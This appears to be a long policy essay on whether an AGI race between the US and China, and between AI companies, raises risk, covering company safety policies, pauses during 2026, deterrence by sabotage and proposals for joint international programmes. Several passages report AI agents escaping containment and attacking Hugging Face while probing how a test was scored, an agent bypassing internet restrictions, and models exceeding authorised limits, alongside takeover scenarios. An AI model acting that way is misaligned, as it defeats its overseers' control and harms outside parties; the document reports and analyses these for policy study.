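Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is racing, and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The Transformer article, written by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, and used it to argue for policies ranging from more data centres to looser copyright rules.

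The finding is more convincing for AGI than for AI in general. American alarm began with a Chinese document, the State Council's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Some of the people behind Biden's export controls came from research institutes and did not sell AI. Politicians of both parties have also adopted the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites remarks by the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. Many of these people no doubt believe what they say. A claim can also be true even if the person making it profits from it, so the origins of the race story don't settle whether China is racing. China's own plans and spending are better evidence.

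The idea of a race with China has become a standard argument against safety rules. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, lobbyists made much the same argument for a moratorium on state AI laws.

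It is less clear that the race argument has changed any outcomes. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had revoked the order the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the race to defend a decision already made. The race argument may have done more to damage cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

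### The race between companies

The companies say they are in a race. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" in such a close race, in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the companies were trapped. He argued that even developers who worry about the technology are afraid to slow down because a competitor could get ahead.

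The news site Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People who believe this may carry on building AI because they expect a rival to build it anyway, which is the situation that the race models describe. They may also think the benefits are worth the risk, in which case they might carry on even without rivals.

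Written policies are better evidence than remarks like these. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

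OpenAI added a similar clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the overall level of risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

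Here the companies themselves give competition as the reason. Anthropic's rule resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. However, both documents concern what a company might do in future, and neither shows that a company has left out a safeguard. The companies may also cite competition because it is more comfortable to blame rivals than to admit that a promise has become too hard to keep.

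Sometimes nobody explains why a company fell short on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to align superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Competition may well have played a part, since OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips to keep up with its rivals. But chips were scarce, and a company with no rivals might also have preferred to use them for products.

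### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test case because something went wrong. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and, as a large group, attacked Hugging Face over several days. Nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

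Much of this happened because nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably obey the rules when breaking them would earn a higher score. The agents were also supposed to be isolated, but by mistake they were not. A developer without rivals could have had both problems. It would probably have run the same kind of test, too, because a developer has to know what a model can do in a cyberattack before deciding whether to release it.

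Competition is more likely to have affected the monitoring. Watching large numbers of agents takes staff and computing power that a company could otherwise use to improve its models, and closer monitoring might have caught the attack on the first day. Frontier companies have people who could do this work. By the end of November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Presumably it could have started this work earlier. Pressure from rivals is a plausible reason why it didn't, but so is a sincere belief that its existing precautions were good enough.

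Similar incidents at other companies don't show whether racing or gaps in knowledge caused the failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly, and Google has also reported an incident. If all the companies are racing and have the same gaps in their knowledge, either explanation could account for similar failures at each of them. A comparison with a frontier developer that isn't racing could help separate the two explanations, but no such developer exists.

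OpenAI's behaviour after the warning is more informative. In September an agent in one of its training runs got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Despite the earlier warning, OpenAI had gone back to training powerful agents before it could reliably contain them, and pressure from rivals is one likely reason. But it stopped the affected run and then paused much more of its work, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

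The July incident is therefore strong evidence that developers can't yet control their systems well, but only weak evidence that competition is the cause. Handing AGI to a single programme would remove the competition, but its developers would start out knowing no more about how to control these systems than developers do now.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, so competition does not always override caution. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and went several weeks without using its riskier training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security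 efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause went further, covering even the use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

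The commentator M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed, because drivers have to obey the flag, while the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In July, some of the companies' own employees called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in September. Anthropic had long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be the safest, but he now wrote that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. He cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a more capable group of agents, if no better aligned, might be able to take over much of the internet within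 six to twelve months.

Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is the most revealing of these cases. Amodei said that nothing had gone wrong and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. Anthropic also had no obvious lead to use up, if American companies really are only a few months apart. Its February policy would have allowed it to carry on, so in this case the weaker promise did not make the company less cautious.

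The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. The announcement came eleven days after the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's argument that slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although there was other good news about the company that day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry should slow down. Restraint still counts if it is self-interested, as Fudenberg and Koh's model allows, but it may not last once speed becomes profitable again.

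OpenAI doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. It wants the whole industry to agree on safety rules, because otherwise careful companies would lose to those that ignore the risks. Even an industry-wide agreement may need a government's help, because a court might treat competitors who agreed on their own to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

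Competition probably affects how long these pauses last more than whether they happen. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for six weeks and still be in front, but if it stops for six months, it will fall behind unless the others stop too. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. A long extension would show much more clearly whether a company is willing to fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety.

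## Would it be safer for one country to win?

The best-known argument for racing is partly about safety. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that urged the United States to build superintelligence before China. He accepted that superintelligence could go disastrously wrong, but thought a democracy with a comfortable lead would have time to make it safe.

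### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's argument has four premises:

1. AGI leads quickly to decisive power. AGI would automate AI research, and superintelligence would follow about a year later, according to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Superintelligence would then speed up every field of science and technology, so its owner could overwhelm any country without it.
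2. A democracy should have this power first. A dictatorship with superintelligence might control people so completely that nobody could ever remove it.
3. If the United States holds back, China takes the lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner insists that China is still in the game.
4. The leader can spend part of a large lead on safety. It could pause for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, and later negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

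Models of racing give some support to the idea that a leader could use its lead to make time for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions without falling behind.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing but give a calculation that explains its appeal. Suppose American officials are about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as superintelligence that nobody controls. Building it then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it, even though doing so might cause human extinction.

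Others have since made related arguments. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could stabilise relations between rivals by bringing clarity sooner. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the race and to avert the existential risks that the winner would still face. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals.

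In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AI as a national security issue, but it has loosened its export controls. Dubach adds that research on how AI systems deceive weakens Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. These points are a problem for the case for racing, which depends on a government that will first protect its lead and then give some of it up.

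### Would a lead be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country with very advanced AI might defeat one that had only today's AI, but they doubt that it would defeat one whose AI was slightly worse. If AI improves in small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15 but have little advantage over one at step 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly enough that better software might not produce better armies for some time.

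Spies could also close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale and put AI companies at level two or three. A developer at the highest level can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Aschenbrenner shares this worry, and his plan includes much better security. He thinks American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others could steal the weights of an AGI.

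A country seeking a decisive advantage over China or Russia would also have to overcome their nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might do this, by tracking submarines through a "transparent ocean", finding mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

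Supporters of racing can answer that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a huge one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the AI would do a decade's work in a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that developers are most likely to lose control of their AI during such an explosion, and a country can't use an AI it doesn't control to dominate others.

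So decisive power is possible, but a government can't count on getting it from a lead of six to twelve months, which is about the most Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones. If the leading country doesn't gain decisive power, the second can still catch up. Countries might still want to race for the economic benefits, but those are a much weaker reason to risk extinction.

Aschenbrenner's critics object less to his preference for democracies. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt it would stay democratic once a few people controlled superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose the race, and that racing also risks war and loss of control.

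### Would the leader stop for safety?

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to use it up by pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, safety research raises the level of capability that developers know how to handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the level they have actually reached. When tests show that the second level is about to overtake the first, developers have to stop advancing capability.

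Much safety research consists of tests like these. A developer gains little from finding out that a model is dangerous if competition prevents it from stopping. Racing also shortens the time available for research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it.

Aschenbrenner would go fast now and slow down later, when powerful AI could do much of the alignment research. A month's pause then might achieve more than a year's pause today. But the leading country would have to pause when it was closest to winning and its rival was most alarmed. The companies' pauses in 2026 show that a developer can give up a few weeks. It is less clear that a government would do the same. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little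 concern for alignment.

Solving alignment wouldn't be enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad:

- A misaligned AGI takes power.
- A group uses an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes damage one institution after another until society breaks down.
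- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer control their own affairs, although every system does what its owner asks.

Alignment research directly addresses only the first of these. The others depend at least partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which AI can't speed up nearly as much as it can speed up research. Several of them could also happen years after somebody has "won".

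### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman test whether the racers' position is consistent. They start from the racers' beliefs that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first, then work out what else follows. They don't themselves claim that superintelligence would give its owner this power.

If American officials want to win because they think Chinese superintelligence would leave the United States at China's mercy, they should expect Chinese officials to think the same about American superintelligence. China would then have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, might seem less dangerous to Chinese officials than permanent subjection.

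Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This would be very hard, because China could watch its construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
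- China might think it had a good chance of winning. It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

The last of these exposes a conflict in Aschenbrenner's plan. A larger lead leaves more time for safety work but gives the rival more reason to attack. Better security could keep China from erasing the lead by stealing American models, but China may then decide that only force will work.

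Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to loss of control. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could probably also defeat the American army if it escaped. Only extremely fast progress would give one country such an advantage, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the AI.

The risk of war can also reverse their calculation about the 10% and 20% risks. If an American project had more than about an 11% chance of starting a war as bad as losing control, holding back would be safer.

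However, showing that racers hold inconsistent beliefs doesn't show which belief they should give up. They could reply that competing requires much less certainty than attacking. A government that sees a 20% chance that superintelligence will decide the balance of power has good reason to invest in it, but may not want to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over those odds. China could therefore understand the stakes well enough to race and still not go to war. This is probably the racers' best answer to the charge of inconsistency, though it becomes weaker as superintelligence gets closer and doubts about its importance disappear.

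Rendall and colleagues are also cautious about predicting a preventive war. They expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they aren't sure an attack would destroy a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power for doing something apparently harmless, but they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

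Work for RAND suggests that the risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make states more or less likely to launch one. Discussing the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the newsletter Import AI sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who persuade leaders to take AGI seriously may lead them to do more to make it safe, but may also make them readier to attack a country that is about to build it.

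A race could also lead to war even if nobody planned to bomb a data centre. Rendall and colleagues worry that it would push armed forces to automate more decisions, possibly including nuclear ones, and leave people less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could overestimate their own strength and enter a war expecting to win. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

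### Does restraint hand the lead to the rival?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view that AGI development is a prisoner's dilemma, then adjust the payoffs in three steps. The table gives one country's payoff in each situation.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
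| After doubting decisive power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. The last row is a stag hunt, in which a country does best by holding back if its rival does too. So on these numbers, the case against racing depends on the benefits of cooperation. A country that expects every agreement to fail could accept the other two adjustments and still race.

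But the table may overstate the payoff for racing alone. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reduce its payoff for that risk. If they lowered it from 3 to 2 in the third row, the game would become a stag hunt even before they added any benefits of cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a stag hunt in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that its rival will, compared with 33% for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why critics of racing think an agreement could work without perfect verification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries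 to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race, but they deny that any rival is certain to race. A country that starts racing because it fears its rival will do so may convince the rival that it has no choice but to race too. There is little sign that the Chinese government is racing to AGI now, so provoking a race seems a greater danger than being the only country to show restraint.

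A country that holds back can still share what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues recommend such sharing between countries because nobody benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. As a precedent, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

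Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that rivals would try to stop one country from building superintelligence, but they see this as a possible source of stability. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any country that seeks dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has little reason to try. They believe the United States and China are already in this position.

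The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its data or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

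Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is easier than defence. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, it would be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. An American Manhattan Project for AGI would also be easy to see from space, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

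They prefer deterrence to a voluntary moratorium because they expect countries to break a treaty that isn't backed by verification or the threat of force. To manage the threats carefully, they think governments should agree on what each stage of escalation means, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers. An AI inspector could check a site and protect the owner's secrets by reporting only whether it was breaking the rules.

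*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this kind of deterrence requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is computing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that developers can improve algorithms without a large data centre, so progress would continue out of sight until they could build dangerous systems with less hardware. They therefore expect MAIM to slow AI down but not to stop it permanently.

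Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a saboteur can more easily avoid detection because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs. But a country won't be deterred by an attack it doesn't notice, and it may blame its rival when a training run fails by accident. AI agents can also attack without orders, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If agents broke into a Chinese laboratory in the same way, Beijing might well take it for American sabotage.

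The red line is also hard to place. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI research becomes automated gradually. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads grew rapidly during 2026, for example, but there was no obvious day on which a rival should have acted. A line at full automation would be clearer, but a rival might not notice that a developer had crossed it until it was too late to respond. Both sides also have to know about the threat and believe it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that in a crisis there is always someone who hasn't got the message.

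The objection about escalation is even more serious. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks during a war. AI could also help developers find and fix their own security weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, a country would have to choose between firing missiles at a nuclear-armed rival and letting the rival's AI project continue.

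The historical examples are only partly reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, even though China had not yet tested a bomb.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence. A race could cause a nuclear crisis too, and they can't say whether a race or deterrence is more likely to cause one. Deterrence might also allow time to improve alignment and negotiate. But they fear that countries threatening each other would train AI to seek power over their enemies, which could make the AI more dangerous to everyone.

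Some strategists would rather avoid such threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or restrict AI progress. It would make the systems around AI more resilient and find ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This would make the United States less afraid of coming second, and so less inclined to race, but it would do little to stop a developer from losing control of its AI.

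Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect countries that want the benefits of more capable AI to accept inspections, because a country that can show its project is safe has less reason to fear sabotage. Deterrence would then lead to the kind of agreement they think countries would break without it.

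## What would a single international AGI programme look like?

Governments could agree to build AGI together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the world would eventually need a "CERN for AGI", according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Others have since used similar names for very different plans. Most would only pool research, while a few would ban comparable work outside the programme.

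Only an exclusive programme would end the race, and then only among its members. It would also be much more demanding for them, because they would have to close, absorb or restrict some of the most valuable companies in the world.

### Pooled research and the example of CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* recounts that none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union in nuclear physics alone, and that they feared Europe would never be independent without it. The French physicist Louis de Broglie had proposed a multinational laboratory in a speech in December 1949. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from that speech until all twelve countries had ratified the treaty.

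Each member of CERN has one vote on its council, which decides by simple majority. Chatham House, a British think tank, sees this as protection against any one country abusing its position. The rule works for particle physics, where a country loses little if the others outvote it. But a country that brought most of the chips and leading companies to an AGI programme would be unlikely to accept the same vote as everyone else.

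CERN's members also never had to give up their own laboratories, and a second accelerator elsewhere didn't threaten them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that CERN and the International Space Station could include rival powers because both projects had little military use. Frontier AI has many military uses.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (August 2025) reviews CERN's history and sorts the many visions of a CERN for AI into five concepts, each capturing a different aspect of what scholars want from such a body. It finds no consistent opinion on the body's form, function or purpose. To compare the five concepts, it proposes using Porter's five forces, a tool companies use to judge whether a market is worth entering. The forces are existing competitors, possible newcomers,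 substitutes, suppliers and customers.

The tool helps identify some practical problems. A joint laboratory training frontier models would have to outbid companies for researchers and buy chips from the same few suppliers. A laboratory that did only safety research would have fewer competitors but would need the companies to let it study their models. The tool applies less well to an exclusive programme, which would eliminate its competitors by law.

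Chatham House considers the safety-only version in detail. Such a laboratory could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as shared robustness tests and auditing tools. But it probably wouldn't control the most capable systems, so it would learn about new dangers only when companies chose to tell it. It wouldn't directly change the race, but it might help indirectly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster safety research makes it easier for competing firms to pace themselves.

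The most detailed plan for pooled research is European. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, set out what a serious version would need. They estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power, and they propose one site for researchers and one to five for computers.

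The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. When Juijn and colleagues wrote it, the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, mostly of an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million.

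A second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes a design for the institution. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Members would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, and two boards of independent experts would oversee the institution's mission and its decisions to scale up and deploy models. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside research, as they do at the American agency ARPA, and in-house teams would handle sensitive work. Companies, member countries and the EU would fund the institution, which would later also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computers.

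Petropoulos and colleagues want the institution to make general-purpose AI that people can trust. They expect this to need new science, because today's safety techniques may not work on much more powerful systems. But they also want Europe to compete at the frontier, and their plan would not stop others from competing there too. If the plan succeeded, it would add another frontier developer, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more risk.

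The programme might not get that far, because its budget is around €10–12 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues answer that DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, so the richest developer won't necessarily win. That is a fair reason to try, but DeepSeek's success also shows how quickly a new laboratory can join a race.

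The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) has a similar effect. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would work alongside the American and Chinese projects. These countries would specialise in reliable AI for industries that need to control their tools, and would have more say over global rules together than any of them has alone. This could benefit them, but it wouldn't give OpenAI or DeepSeek any reason to slow down.

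*A CERN for AI is a distraction* takes its title from this problem and favours an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The post would support joint development only as part of a credible package that included a pause and brought Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a joint laboratory and a ban on its rivals. MAGIC would be exclusive, focused on safety, secure and collective.

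Exclusivity means that only MAGIC could train AI with more than a set amount of compute. Member governments would order cloud companies to block any larger training run and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues expect domestic enforcement to be fairly easy, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. A developer that built its own data centre, as xAI has, could get around this rule, so members would also monitor chips. They could keep a directory of advanced chips and would refuse to export chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. The compute limit would fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

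Work on narrow AI could continue. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples, and say that most current AI work would be unaffected. But a compute threshold measures how much computation goes into a model, not how general the model is, so the developer of a very large narrow model would presumably need an exemption.

MAGIC's approach to safety is the strictest part of the proposal. Its scientists would start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and try to build provably safe systems with the same abilities. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the systems more capable. If they couldn't prove a system was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

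Nobody has proved a system like GPT-4 safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for the safer designs they hope to find. If MAGIC kept to its own rule, it might never build AGI. Until it had that proof, the world would in effect have a ban on AGI and a well-funded research institute. Supporters of a ban may consider this an advantage, but a government that joined because it wanted AGI would probably press MAGIC to relax the rule.

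The consortium wouldn't have to hurry. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals, pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute so that its researchers aren't drawn into a race with anyone outside. Under these proposals, MAGIC would innovate only once world leaders and AI experts had decided that doing so was safe.

Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet and divide its work so that few scientists saw all of it. Staff would have to accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, prison for leaking secrets and a ban on similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Manhattan Project, which employed around 130,000 people at its peak. However, that project is as much a warning as a model, because its secrets leaked to the Soviet Union.

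Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked from a laboratory like this. For example, researchers might make AI safer by getting the same abilities out of a smaller system that people understand better. If that method leaked, somebody could use it to make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its safety research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They recognise that this could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

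The last feature, collective membership, is meant to make the ban acceptable. A few powerful states such as the United States and China could start MAGIC, but every country could join and share in the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the benefits to begin with scientific discoveries from narrow AI, perhaps new medicines, and only later to include general-purpose systems that do much of the world's work. All members would observe the ban, but only a small, carefully chosen group of researchers would see the most advanced AI.

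Hausenloy and colleagues leave it to others to work out whether governments would agree to MAGIC and what laws they would need. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first ban large training runs at home and later combine their bans in a treaty. MAGIC's members would still have to decide, for example, who judges whether a system is safe and what happens if American and Chinese representatives disagree.

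### The original Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) addresses questions like these by describing how the United States came to share communications satellite technology, in which it had a large lead.

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but America was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory. A worldwide satellite network would impress developing countries and help keep them from turning communist. The market alone would probably have produced a monopoly owned by the telephone company AT&T that served only rich countries. Congress therefore created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 and told it to set up a global system with other nations.

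In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they got a share of the profits, access to the technology and the right to run their own ground stations. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

Each country's votes depended on its international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii and Guam. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. It could therefore win any ordinary vote and block any proposal.

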